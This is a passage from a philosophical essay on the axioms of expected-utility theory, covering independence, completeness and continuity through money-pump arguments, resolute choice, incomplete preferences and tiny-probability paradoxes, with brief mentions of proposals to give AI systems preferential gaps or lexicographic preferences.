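A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even if she would have chosen differently without a plan. She takes the million at the choice point and pays nothing. By the standards she had at the start, she does better than the other two choosers, but she has to turn down a gamble that now looks better to her than the million.

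### Hammond's derivation of independence

The economist Peter Hammond derives independence from conditions on how an agent behaves in problems like this one. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, begins with decision trees instead of preferences. A tree contains choice points, chance events with known probabilities, and a consequence at the end of every path. A behaviour norm specifies which moves are acceptable at each choice point. Hammond imposes three conditions on the norm:

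- **Unrestricted domain:** it covers every possible finite tree.
- **Consistency:** it recommends the same moves at a choice point whether that point belongs to a larger tree or begins a tree of its own.
- **Consequentialism:** if two trees make the same lotteries available, it leads to the same lotteries in both.

To see how independence follows, take any lotteries X, Y and Z and compare three trees:

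1. The agent chooses between X and Y.
2. With probability p, the agent reaches a choice between X and Y. Otherwise it gets Z.
3. The agent chooses immediately between pX + (1 − p)Z and pY + (1 − p)Z.

Suppose the norm selects X in the first tree. By consistency, it also selects X at the choice point in the second, so the agent's behaviour in that tree amounts to pX + (1 − p)Z. The second and third trees offer the same two lotteries, so by consequentialism the norm must select pX + (1 − p)Z in the third. The agent therefore ranks the mixtures the same way as X and Y, as independence requires. The unrestricted domain ensures that the norm applies to all three trees.

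The same conditions also make the agent's preferences complete and transitive, though Hammond needs a further condition for continuity. His argument relies mainly on consistency and consequentialism, and each of our players violates one of them. The naive and sophisticated choosers would pick A over B in a single choice but end up with B when the choice comes in two stages, so they violate consequentialism. The resolute chooser gets A either way, but she violates consistency because she takes the million at a choice point where she would gamble if that were the whole game.

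Hammond considers consistency almost a tautology, because an agent at a choice point faces only what remains of the tree. If an earlier resolution still matters, he would count keeping or breaking it among the consequences. He also admits that consequentialism is a tautology unless we specify what counts as a consequence. Anand's dilemma about descriptions therefore applies here too. If the consequences include the risks the player ran earlier, her choices need not violate Hammond's conditions, but otherwise Hammond must explain why she should ignore those risks.

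Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, offers a more intuitive basis for the argument. He borrows an example from Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems trifling, though he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. Hammond argues that a rational agent avoids mistakes it could have foreseen, as opposed to bad luck, and he proves that avoiding them in every decision tree requires independence. But our player thinks at the start that gambling would be a mistake, and by the choice point she has come to think the mistake would be not gambling. She cannot tell from the idea of regret alone which view to trust.

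### Machina on risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the assumption that an agent at a choice point should ignore the parts of the decision tree she can no longer reach. On his view, she has borne the risks she ran even if nothing came of them, and they can still affect how she ranks her remaining options.

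His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply pick one. This violates independence, under which an even chance of two equally good outcomes is no better than either of them. If the coin favours her daughter, her son could object that his mother still prefers a toss to handing the treat over. If she considered only what could still happen, she would have to keep tossing and would never give the treat to anyone, but she can sensibly reply that he has had his chance.

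If our player reasons this way, she keeps the other 89 tickets in her calculation when she reaches the choice point. The million still scores 1 and the gamble still scores 0.9901, so she takes the million. She follows her plan because she still prefers it, so she has no reason to pay someone to remove the gamble.

However, suppose a second player, with the same attitude to risk, gets the same choice between a million and L without drawing a ticket. She gambles. The two players have the same options with the same odds, and they choose differently only because of tickets that can no longer win. The mother can explain why the toss matters, since it made the decision fair, but a defender of independence can then count a treat won in a fair toss as a different outcome from a treat given outright, so that the mother no longer violates the axiom. The first player cares only about money and has no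 such explanation. Machina's approach also needs some rule about which past risks count, because the player took many other risks before this game.

### McClennen's defence of resolute choice

In *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), a chapter of his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, Edward McClennen separates the conditions that Hammond combines. He finds that Hammond's principle requires an agent to judge a single choice of plan by its consequences, and to reach the same result whether she chooses the whole plan at once or in stages. A resolute chooser can accept both requirements, but she rejects separability, the condition that her choice at each point depend only on what remains of the decision tree.

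McClennen defends this on pragmatic grounds. The sophisticated player finishes with $991,000 whatever ticket she draws, while the resolute player finishes with $1 million. Even at the choice point, the resolute player is $9,000 better off than if she had paid to remove the gamble. She does better by her own standards because she can trust herself to keep to a plan.

*Money-Pump Arguments* holds that this reason no longer applies once she reaches the choice point. Her alternative to the million is then the gamble, which she prefers, not the $991,000. Gustafsson also asks what being resolute involves. If the player takes the million while still preferring the gamble, she acts against a preference that already reflects everything she cares about. If making the plan changes her preferences, she avoids exploitation only by giving up the preferences that exposed her to it, which suggests they were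 irrational. If the plan makes her unable to gamble, she has used an option that the original game did not include, and an exploiter could make that option expensive. She might instead care about keeping to her plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson doubts that a past decision gives her any reason to do so.

These are serious objections to the claim that rationality requires resolve, but they are less decisive against McClennen's more practical point. People who can choose resolutely get what they wanted at the start without having to pay for it, and that counts in favour of resolute choice if rationality is a matter of taking good means to one's ends.

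### Seidenfeld on what to give up

Someone who finds expected-utility theory too strict could drop either independence or ordering, the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive. In *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (1988), Teddy Seidenfeld argues that dropping independence is worse because it makes agents incoherent when they choose in sequence.

His argument relies on the principle that replacing an option at a choice point with another the agent would find equally good at that point should not affect which plans the agent finds acceptable. Our player violates this principle. At the choice point, she would be indifferent between L and E, a guaranteed prize with the same utility of about 1.65. At the start, however, planning to take E is worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.65, or about 1.0079, while planning to take L is worth 0.9901. The sure million is worth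 1, so she would plan to take E but not L.

An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid this problem. Suppose it has several utility functions and prefers one lottery to another only if the first has higher expected utility under all of them. Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the differences in expected utility but never reverses them, so the agent's preferences at the start agree with its preferences at the choice point. If it has no preference between two options at the choice point, it also has none between the corresponding plans.

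In *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, Rabinowicz notes the natural complaint that the substitution principle begs the question. The player can say that E and L are equally good by themselves but not as parts of a larger lottery, because L adds a chance of winning nothing to a plan that otherwise guarantees a million. Critics of independence believe exactly this. Seidenfeld offered a separate proof of the principle, which he and Rabinowicz then debated. Without such a proof, the argument shows that incomplete preferences are easier to combine with Hammond's view of sequential choice, but it gives McClennen or Machina little reason to accept that view.

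### Gustafsson's money pumps for independence

*What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* criticises Hammond's argument and proposes another with the same aim, based on sure losses. Gustafsson's money pumps also rely on sure losses. In his simplest pump for independence, the victim pays at the start to avoid a later choice, as our player does when she gives up $9,000. Her payment ends the series, as in the Upfront Money Pump.

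That pump requires the player to prefer either L or the million at the choice point. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, generalises an argument by Raiffa that needs only Allais's two preferences. A fair coin determines which lottery the player holds. If it lands heads, she has D and can pay a dollar to swap it for C. If tails, she has B and can pay a dollar to swap it for A. She prefers C to D and A to B by more than a dollar, so she pays either way. But her overall chances before the toss are the same with or without the swaps.

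| Before the toss | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| She will keep B or D | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| She will swap for A or C | 5% | 50% | 45% |

*Money-Pump Arguments* adds an offer at the start. Suppose the player can pay 50 cents to cancel the later offers and keep whichever lottery the coin gives her. A sophisticated player accepts, because she would otherwise pay a dollar for the same chances. She has then paid for what she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

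The same trades work against Ellsberg's choices. If a coin decides between a bet on black and a bet on "red or yellow", the player has an even chance of $100 whatever colour the ball is. She has the same chance if the coin decides between red and "black or yellow". But after the toss, someone with Ellsberg's preferences would pay to swap black for red, or "red or yellow" for "black or yellow".

Buchak cannot reply that the player is right to pay for the swaps. As Gustafsson points out, she accepts that a lottery is worse if it gives the same chances of lower prizes. She has to challenge another part of the argument, such as the idea that the player should judge each swap without considering how the coin might have landed.

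The pumps also prove less than the full independence axiom. If someone prefers X to Y, the pumps rule out preferring the mixture that contains Y to the one that contains X, but they don't rule out indifference between the mixtures. Gustafsson shows why this matters with an invented theory that values a lottery at the probability of a good outcome minus the probability of a "cancelling" outcome, or at zero if the result would be negative. The theory ranks a good outcome above a neutral one, but it values an even chance of a good or a cancelling outcome at zero, the same as an even chance of a neutral or a cancelling one. It satisfies completeness, transitivity and continuity, and the simple pump does not work against it, yet it is not expected-utility theory.

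Gustafsson excludes such ties by making X slightly worse while keeping it preferred to Y. The mixture containing X should now be worse than the mixture containing Y, so the simple pump works again. This step requires transitivity and a stronger assumption that lowering a prize makes a lottery worse. The full argument also assumes completeness, because otherwise an agent might neither prefer one mixture to the other nor be indifferent between them.

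### Paying to avoid free information

Critics of risk-weighted utility also object that it can lead people to avoid free information. Suppose our player has drawn a ticket but not looked at it, and must choose between A and B. Someone offers to tell her, for free, whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, both options pay a million. If it is, B becomes a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and she will choose it. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing B, which is worth 0.9901 to her. Without the information she would choose A, which is worth 1, so she turns the offer down and would pay up to $9,900 not to be told.

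An expected-utility maximiser never has this problem. It could ignore the answer and choose as it would have without it, so picking the best option after each possible answer gives at least as high an average utility. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. The proof does not apply to Buchak's rule, because the risk-weighted value of a plan is not the average of its values after each answer.

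Buchak accepts that under her rule people should sometimes refuse free information, and argues that this can be rational. Evidence can mislead, in the sense that someone who acts on it may do worse than if she had never received it. With the news, our player ends up a million dollars worse off if she holds ticket 1 and four million better off if she holds any of tickets 2 to 11. Someone who gives extra weight to the worse cases may decide that the small chance of losing a million matters more.

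That caution is coherent, but it does not fully explain why she would pay to stay ignorant. She could listen to the news and still choose A. A resolute player would do that, and so would one who reasons as Machina recommends. She has reason to avoid the news only because she expects to respond to it in a way she now disapproves of.

### Whether unreachable outcomes can matter

The dispute depends on separability, which Gustafsson also used to argue against circular preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he says that outcomes that can no longer happen are like sunk costs. Money already lost is no reason to choose one option over another, and the million our player would have won with ticket 50 is equally out of reach.

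Separability resembles independence, but it concerns outcomes that can no longer happen rather than ones that still might. The player might reasonably care about how badly things could still go but not about what can no longer happen. She can then reject independence and accept separability, but she must sometimes pay for what she could have had for free. To avoid those payments without accepting independence, she has to let outcomes that are no longer possible affect her choices.

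## Completeness

The proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem used completeness to infer indifference from a lack of preference, and Gustafsson's full argument for independence also relies on completeness. But someone who prefers neither of two options may not find them equally good. She may compare them carefully and still have no view about which is better.

### The small-improvement argument

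In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) describe someone who could become a lawyer or a poet. Law would pay better, but poetry would be more fulfilling. She has no exact way of trading money against fulfilment, and she prefers neither career.

If she were indifferent between law and poetry, an extra dollar of salary in law would make her prefer law. She prefers law with the dollar to law without it, and law without it would be exactly as good to her as poetry, so the preference follows by transitivity. If the dollar doesn't make her prefer law, she isn't indifferent. She has a preferential gap, a lack of preference that a small improvement to one option does not turn into a preference. The philosopher Joseph Raz called this insensitivity the "mark of incommensurability". A large enough raise might still make her prefer law. If no raise could, because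 she put any gain in fulfilment above any sum of money, her preferences could be complete and would violate continuity instead.

The argument depends on transitivity, so a defender of completeness can answer that she is indifferent between poetry and both versions of law, much as a coffee drinker may be indifferent between cups that differ by a grain of sugar. This answer keeps completeness but gives up transitivity. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) claim that such arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably do so only if the preferences are complete. If the would-be poet's preferences are incomplete, she can choose any option as long as she prefers no other to it, which here means poetry or the better-paid version of law.

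### Three explanations of the gap

On Raz's view, the two careers are incommensurable: neither is better, and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang thinks they can still be comparable. She adds a fourth relation, parity, to "better than", "worse than" and "equally good". Her best-known argument compares Mozart with Michelangelo. Mozart was plainly a better artist than some talentless sculptor. We can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that runs from him to Michelangelo. Chang thinks that one small improvement cannot turn a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart. Yet neither seems better, and a slightly improved Michelangelo would not be better than Mozart, so they are not equally good. A critic can reject the claim about small improvements, since many of them together can cross a vague boundary.

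Others hold that a complete ranking exists, but that the person does not know it or it is vague. If she thinks law might be better or worse than poetry by the equivalent of $10,000 a year, an extra dollar would hardly affect her uncertainty. "Better than" may instead be vague in the way "bald" is, a possibility Broome explored in a 1997 essay.

These explanations concern how the careers compare in value, while the axiom concerns preferences. *Hard Choices Made Harder* describes ambivalence as a state of desire that may correspond to a belief about value but is not the same thing. The explanations still matter for the axiom. If she is only ignorant of the true ranking, she could weigh the possible rankings by their probabilities and arrive at complete preferences. But if the careers are incommensurable or on a par, there is no such ranking for her to be ignorant of.

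Completeness also does not require a person to have considered every pair of options. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two things if one compared them. He likens this to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing every sum. On his account, the would-be poet's preferences have a gap only if comparing the careers would leave her without a ranking.

### Agreement among utility functions

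The mathematician Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. He thought it was inaccurate about real life, like some of the other axioms, but unlike them was hard to accept even as a norm. As Nurmi notes in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, Aumann also built a theory of utility without it. His utility function gives a higher number to whichever option the agent prefers, but it also gives numbers to options the agent cannot rank, so we can't recover the agent's preferences from it.

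In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem by using a set of utility functions. They dropped completeness, kept transitivity and independence, and used a stronger form of continuity. They proved that for any such preferences there is a set U of utility functions such that

L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every function u in U.

The agent finds L at least as good as M when L's expected utility is at least as high as M's under every utility function in the set. If L has the higher expected utility under one function and M under another, the agent does not rank the two lotteries. When the set contains a single function, the theory reduces to ordinary expected-utility theory.

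Francis and Gustafsson illustrate this with a choice between job offers. Suppose the applicant has two utility functions, both measured in thousands of dollars. One values a day's holiday at $1,000 and the other at $4,000. She can choose a balanced package, a high salary, or a coin toss between the high salary and a long holiday.

| Option | Salary | Days of holiday | Utility at $1,000 a day | Utility at $4,000 a day |
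|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced package | $160,000 | 35 | 195 | 300 |
| High salary | $200,000 | 5 | 205 | 220 |
| Coin toss | $200,000 or $100,000 | 5 or 55 | 180 | 270 |

Both functions score the balanced package above the coin toss, so she prefers the package. They disagree about whether the high salary is better than either of the other options, so her preferences don't rank it against either one. Another $1,000 of salary would raise its scores to 206 and 221, but the functions would still disagree on both comparisons.

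She also prefers the balanced package to the coin toss without preferring it to either prize. The first function ranks the high salary above the balanced package, and the second ranks the long holiday above it, with a score of 320. But whatever she thinks a day off is worth, the balanced package is better than the coin toss because it offers more money and more holiday than the toss does on average.

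Incompleteness can come from beliefs as well as tastes. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* drops completeness from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty and gets a set of expected utilities instead of one. Hill's *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (2016) proposes that people lack a preference when their confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. Someone might readily bet $5 on a football match but have no settled preference about betting her house on it.

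Incomplete preferences are hard to detect from people's choices, because people who cannot compare two options usually still pick one. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each option an upper and a lower utility instead of a single number, which allows some options to be incomparable. They show that even aggregate data on how many people chose each option can sometimes rule out the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete, if the researcher has a suitable additional variable. They apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

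### The money pump for completeness

Suppose the would-be poet holds a contract to practise law, A. Let A-minus be the same contract with a dollar less pay, and let B be the career in poetry. She prefers A to A-minus and has a gap between B and each of them. She then gets two offers, which she knows about in advance:

1. She can swap A for B.
2. If she does, she can swap B for A-minus.

Neither swap goes against her preferences. But if she makes both, she ends up with A-minus when she could have kept A.

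Gustafsson calls this a non-forcing pump, because the agent may go along with it but doesn't have to. She could keep A or stop at B, and the exploiter would then have no guaranteed gain. The pump is still a problem for her if nothing in her preferences makes it irrational to accept both offers.

The simplest reply is that she can refuse any option that is worse than one she turned down earlier. After giving up A for B, she would then refuse A-minus. Mandler (2025) argues in *The Rationality of Choice* that people can also protect themselves by keeping what they have unless they are offered something unambiguously better. The lawyer would keep law when offered poetry, and if she had started as a poet, she would have kept poetry. To someone who saw only her choices, her preferences would seem to change with her job. Behavioural economists have found that people often demand more to give up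 a thing than they would pay to get it, and they usually count this as an anomaly. Mandler thinks we should expect it from rational people with incomplete preferences. He adds that the theory makes predictions because it explains all their choices over time with one set of judgements, whereas an economist who gives people a new preference at every decision can explain any choice.

Keeping the status quo prevents losses, but someone who considers each offer separately may miss a gain. If the second offer were law with a dollar *more*, she could get it only by first accepting poetry, which she would refuse because she doesn't prefer it to law. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences lead an agent to choose a dominated strategy. Wentworth had earlier seen nothing wrong with an agent that wouldn't trade between anchovy and mushroom pizza in either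 direction.

### Petersen's rule

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) disputes Wentworth and Lorell's claim, partly in support of a proposal to design AI systems with preferential gaps. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and, when they leave it free to choose, it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent first finds the plans that are acceptable given what it can still get. If several remain, it must avoid any that was worse than another plan at an earlier stage.

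In the money pump, the lawyer can end up with A, B or A-minus. She rules out any plan that ends in A-minus because A is better. If she swaps A for B and is then offered A-minus, either would be acceptable by itself, but she keeps B because she has already ruled out ending with A-minus. If the second swap would instead give her A plus a dollar, accepting both swaps is better than keeping A, and she can follow that plan.

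Petersen proves that this works for both naive and sophisticated choosers who know what they will face, as long as their preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. The result also holds for sophisticated choosers facing chance events, and for naive ones if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A person who made Allais's choices could avoid a loss by being resolute, but she had to turn down a gamble she preferred. Petersen's agent never acts against a preference, because its past choices only break ties.

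A critic might suspect that such an agent's preferences become complete in practice, because once the lawyer has swapped A for B, she will always choose B over A-minus, as if she preferred it. Petersen compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but it could have set off towards either. He also considers agents that face decisions they hadn't foreseen. If those decisions involve no new options, the agent's behaviour fills none of the gaps in its preferences. If they do involve new options, there is a permanent limit on how many gaps it can fill.

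One commenter on the essay objected that the rule moves the whole problem to the first moment, when the agent settles on a plan. This is a fair description, and it implies that we cannot tell from a single sequence of choices whether an agent has gaps in its preferences. But it does not show that the agent had a preference when it chose the plan.

### Gustafsson's answer

Gustafsson considers an agent that sticks to its plan unless it prefers to do something else. He sees nothing irrational about abandoning the plan in the last choice, between B and A-minus. The lawyer ruled out A-minus at the start only because she could have A. Now that she can't, A-minus is no worse than her only other option, B.

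The rule also makes choice depend on the past. Suppose two people with the same preferences must each choose between poetry and law at a dollar below full pay. One gave up a contract for law at full pay to get this choice, while the other never had that contract. Petersen's rule requires the first to choose poetry but lets the second choose either. This conflicts with separability, since both have the same options left.

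Gustafsson designs a longer series of offers, the Precaution Money Pump, to turn the lawyer's possible loss into one that she must accept. The lawyer again holds A and knows every offer in advance. The series ends as soon as she accepts an offer.

1. She can pay $1 to keep A.
2. If she refuses, she can pay $2 to keep A.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for B.
4. If she refuses that too, she can swap A for B-minus, which is poetry with a dollar less pay.

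She keeps A for free if she refuses all four offers. But at offer 4 she has a gap between A and B-minus, so she might take either. Refusing B at offer 3 could therefore leave her with B-minus, which is worse than B, and could not get her anything she prefers to B. Gustafsson thinks she should be cautious and take B. At offer 2 she then chooses between paying $2 to keep A and getting B, and since she has a gap between these, she might do either. Refusing at offer 1 could therefore cost her $2 and could not lead to anything she prefers to paying $1, so she pays the $1.

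The obvious objection is that she could refuse every offer. If she is sure she would keep A at the end, she runs no risk by refusing B. Gustafsson replies by returning to the two-step pump. Accepting both swaps there is irrational, so at least one swap must be irrational. The second can't be, because A is no longer available, so the first must be. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person will in fact do later. It follows that the first swap is irrational even if she refuses the second.

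This conclusion is hard to believe, because it means that a lawyer who leaves to write poetry, knowing that her firm would take her back for a dollar less, is irrational even if she remains a poet for life and always knew she would. Francis and Gustafsson themselves say that the money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pump against circular ones. A defender of incomplete preferences can reject separability for ties, or deny that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, similarly uses a puzzle about choosing between a scuba diving holiday and a safari to argue that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. He also argues that the link between what we prefer and what we may rationally choose is less simple than most people assume.

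### Hare's opaque boxes

Incomplete preferences also raise a difficulty that involves only one choice, which comes from Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). *Hard Choices Made Harder* describes a version with two opaque boxes, a regular one and a larger one. A fair coin toss has decided which box holds a voucher for a ski holiday and which holds a voucher for a safari. You neither prefer one holiday to the other nor are indifferent between them, and someone has added a dollar to the larger box.

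| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Ski holiday | Safari |
| Larger | Safari and $1 | Ski holiday and $1 |

Two plausible principles conflict over whether you must prefer the larger box. Under stochastic dominance, you should prefer one gamble to another if it offers the same chances of outcomes you like more. Each box has an even chance of holding either holiday, and the larger one adds a dollar in both cases, so by this principle you must prefer it.

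Under the other principle, statewise maximality, you may lack a preference for one gamble over another if you know that you won't prefer its outcome to the other's. If the coin landed heads, the larger box holds a safari and a dollar, which you don't prefer to the ski holiday in the other box. If it landed tails, the larger box holds a ski holiday and a dollar, which you don't prefer to the safari in the other. Since you would have no preference for the larger box if you could see inside both, it seems you need not have one now.

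Francis and Gustafsson answer that you can't always adopt the attitudes you would have if you knew everything. Suppose one box holds an extra dollar if the coin landed heads, and another holds it if the coin landed tails. You know you would prefer one box once you looked, but you should be indifferent beforehand. They also argue that the features you care about favour the larger box. If the prizes are careers in law and poetry, for example, the larger box offers the same average fulfilment as the regular one and a higher average salary.

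A set of utility functions gives the same answer. Each function assigns both boxes the same average value from the holidays and then adds something for the dollar, so every function ranks the box with the dollar higher. Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also defends stochastic dominance for outcomes that we can't compare. Other philosophers, including Miriam Schoenfield, have defended versions of statewise maximality.

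A stronger version of statewise maximality, on which we ignore the states where we have no preference and decide by the rest, is harder to defend. Let S be the ski holiday, S+ the ski holiday plus a dollar, and F the safari. In three equally likely states, one gamble pays S+, F and S, a second pays S, S+ and F, and a third pays F, S and S+. The first beats the second in state 1, the second beats the third in state 2, and the third beats the first in state 3. All the other comparisons involve gaps, so this rule produces a circle of preferences.

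Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for taking the dollar. They begin with prizes that a person can compare, such as an apple and poison. If a fair coin decides which she gets, she should not care which side brings the apple. The same is true of an orange and poison. They then consider four gambles on three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Apple | Orange | Poison |
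| Second | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Third | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Fourth | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble after the first only swaps poison with a fruit in the one before. By the sure-thing principle, she can ignore the state that stays the same, so she is indifferent at each step. By transitivity, she is indifferent between the first gamble and the fourth. Both give poison in state 3, so she can ignore that state too, which leaves an even chance of an apple or an orange. She therefore doesn't care which state brings which fruit, although she still can't compare the fruits. If the same holds for the holidays, the boxes would be equally good without the dollar, so the dollar makes the larger one better.

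Someone who rejects the sure-thing principle can resist this proof. Buchak rejects the principle, but she still ranks lotteries by their chances, so she has no reason to object to taking the dollar. Regret theorists are best placed to refuse the dollar, because they care which outcomes occur in the same state.

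## Continuity

Continuity, the last of the four axioms, requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and another is worse. The axiom has attracted less criticism than the other three, and Fishburn wrote in 1988 that theorists worried little about possible violations. But it is hard to defend as a requirement of rationality, even for people who accept the rest of the theory.

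### A dollar and the risk of death

In Fishburn's standard example, a woman prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and winning $1 to execution. Continuity then requires her to accept some risk of execution for the extra dollar. Let $2 have a utility of 1 and execution a utility of 0. If $1 has a utility of 0.999999999, she should take any risk below one in a billion. A higher utility for $1 makes the acceptable risk smaller, but it reaches zero only if $1 also has a utility of 1, in which case she would no longer prefer $2 to $1.

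Fishburn gives another example, which involves only money. Someone can take $10,000,000 for certain or a gamble that pays $10,000,020 if a fair coin lands heads at least once in a fixed number of tosses, and nothing otherwise. If her utility is proportional to money, the gamble becomes better than the sure sum at 19 tosses, when the chance of no heads is 1 in 524,288. If she prefers the sure sum no matter how many tosses are allowed, she violates continuity.

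The usual defence of the axiom is that people routinely accept tiny risks of death. In *Summary*, a digest of a paper about tiny probabilities, Francis notes that a car might kill you on the way to the shops, but that it would be unreasonably timid to stay home and run out of toilet paper.

To test this defence, we need a case in which the trip makes death more likely overall. Even someone who cared only about survival would go to the shops, because staying at home has its own dangers and a person who never fetches food will not live long. Suppose instead that two shops sell the same thing and the one across the road charges a dollar less. A shopper who crosses for the dollar, knowing that this slightly raises her risk of dying, does not put survival above every sum of money. Plenty of people would cross, but some of them will not have thought about the risk, or will have treated it as zero,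 and we can't infer from their behaviour what they would choose if they weighed it.

Even if the shopper does weigh the risk, she shows only that her own preferences over death and dollars are continuous, not that her neighbour is irrational for refusing to cross. The axiom also applies to every other set of three outcomes, including those about which people may feel more strongly, such as a set containing a dollar for themselves and the death of their child.

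### A list of utilities instead of one

If we drop continuity and keep the other three axioms, most of expected-utility theory still holds. As Fishburn reports, Hausner proved in 1954 that such preferences can still be represented by utilities, but each outcome may need a list of utilities instead of a single number. We prefer the lottery with the higher average first utility, and if the two lotteries tie, we compare the averages of the second utility, and so on. With finitely many outcomes, the list is always shorter than the number of outcomes. These preferences are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words in the same way, and some proposals for safe AI systems adopt them deliberately.

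The woman who refuses every risk of death needs two utilities. The first is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. The second is the money she wins, or 0 if she dies.

| Option | Average of first utility | Average of second utility |
|---|---|---|
| $1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| $2, with a one-in-a-billion risk of death | 0.999999999 | 1.999999998 |
| $1, with a 1% risk of death | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| $2, with a 1% risk of death | 0.99 | 1.98 |

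She prefers the first option to the second because it gives her a higher chance of survival. She prefers the fourth to the third because the risks are equal and the fourth offers more money.

Such ties are rare. Suppose she is choosing between two jobs, each with an annual risk of death between 0 and 1 in 1,000. If she knows the risks to the nearest 1 in 10,000, each job's risk has 11 possible values, and if these are equally likely, the jobs tie one time in 11. If she knows the risks to the nearest one in a million, they tie one time in 1,001. At one in a billion, they tie about one time in a million, and if the risk can be any number in the range, the chance of an exact tie is zero. The more precisely she knows the risks, the less often salary affects her choice. She would take a $20,000 job over a $200,000 one to avoid an extra one-in-a-billion risk of death.

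She could give money a larger role by rounding risks to the nearest one in a million, but she would then violate independence. She would prefer $1 with no risk to $2 with a risk of two in a million. If we mix each with a 90% chance of a safe dollar, the risk in the second lottery falls to 0.2 in a million, which she rounds to zero. She then treats the lotteries as equally safe and prefers the second because it offers more money. If she instead treated any two risks as equal when they differed by less than one in a million, small differences could add up to a large one, and her preferences would no longer be transitive.

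### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Continuity also implies that for any given prize, however good, some chance of it is too small to be worth giving up something good for certain. An agent who obeys the axioms may still give up a great deal for a tiny chance of something enormous, because for any given chance there may be a prize large enough to justify the sacrifice. If an agent's utilities have no upper limit, it will give up any sure good for a one-in-a-trillion chance of something more than a trillion times as good.

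*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that this problem also arises for people who do not maximise expected utility. In its example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that is good for 10 years but works only with probability 0.999. Each further trade also multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

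Beckstead and Thomas generalise the story into a choice between three unwelcome properties. A theory is *reckless* if, for any sure payoff and any positive probability, however tiny, some larger payoff with that probability is better. It is *timid* if, however strictly we define a slight drop in probability, there is some payoff whose slight drop in probability no increase in size can outweigh. It is *non-transitive* if A can be better than B and B better than C while A is not better than C. The argument has four steps:

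1. Start with any good payoff for certain.
2. If the theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff makes up for a slight drop in its probability. The new prospect is then better than the old one.
3. Repeat this until the probability is as low as you like. A finite number of slight drops is enough.
4. By transitivity, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

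By definition, if a theory is not timid, there is a standard of slightness by which every slight drop in probability can be outweighed. This rules out the possibility that the drops shrink so quickly that the probability never falls below some threshold, because a slight drop that crosses the threshold can also be outweighed. The argument does not use independence, continuity or completeness. It also applies to an agent with a preferential gap between two of the devil's tickets, because a theory counts as timid even if the old ticket is merely no worse than the new one.

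Expected-utility theory is reckless if utility has no upper bound and timid if it has one. As an example of timidity, suppose the utility of t years is t/(t + 50), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. After five trades, you have a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, with an expected utility of 0.9945. The sixth trade would lower the chance to 99.4%, so its expected utility could not exceed 0.9940. To maximize expected utility, you should therefore refuse it, even if the devil offered a billion times as many years.

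The kind of caution Buchak defends does not solve the problem. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion, but a prize with a utility of more than a trillion still outweighs a sure utility of 1. Another proposal, dating back to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli, is to ignore very improbable outcomes. But ten happy years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, and it would be absurd to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the proposal with a timid theory that ignores only the best and worst extremes of a lottery, except to break ties.

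Timidity has problems of its own. Suppose a machine will save 1,000 lives with probability 0.1, and a timid theory holds that this is no worse than saving any number of lives with probability 0.099. We modify the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives with probability 0.099 and 999 with probability 0.001. This looks like a clear improvement, since at worst one more person dies. We can keep multiplying the larger number by 10 and subtracting one life from the smaller. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10^1,003 people with probability 0.099 and nobody otherwise. A timid theory that respects transitivity must hold that at least one of these changes was not an improvement.

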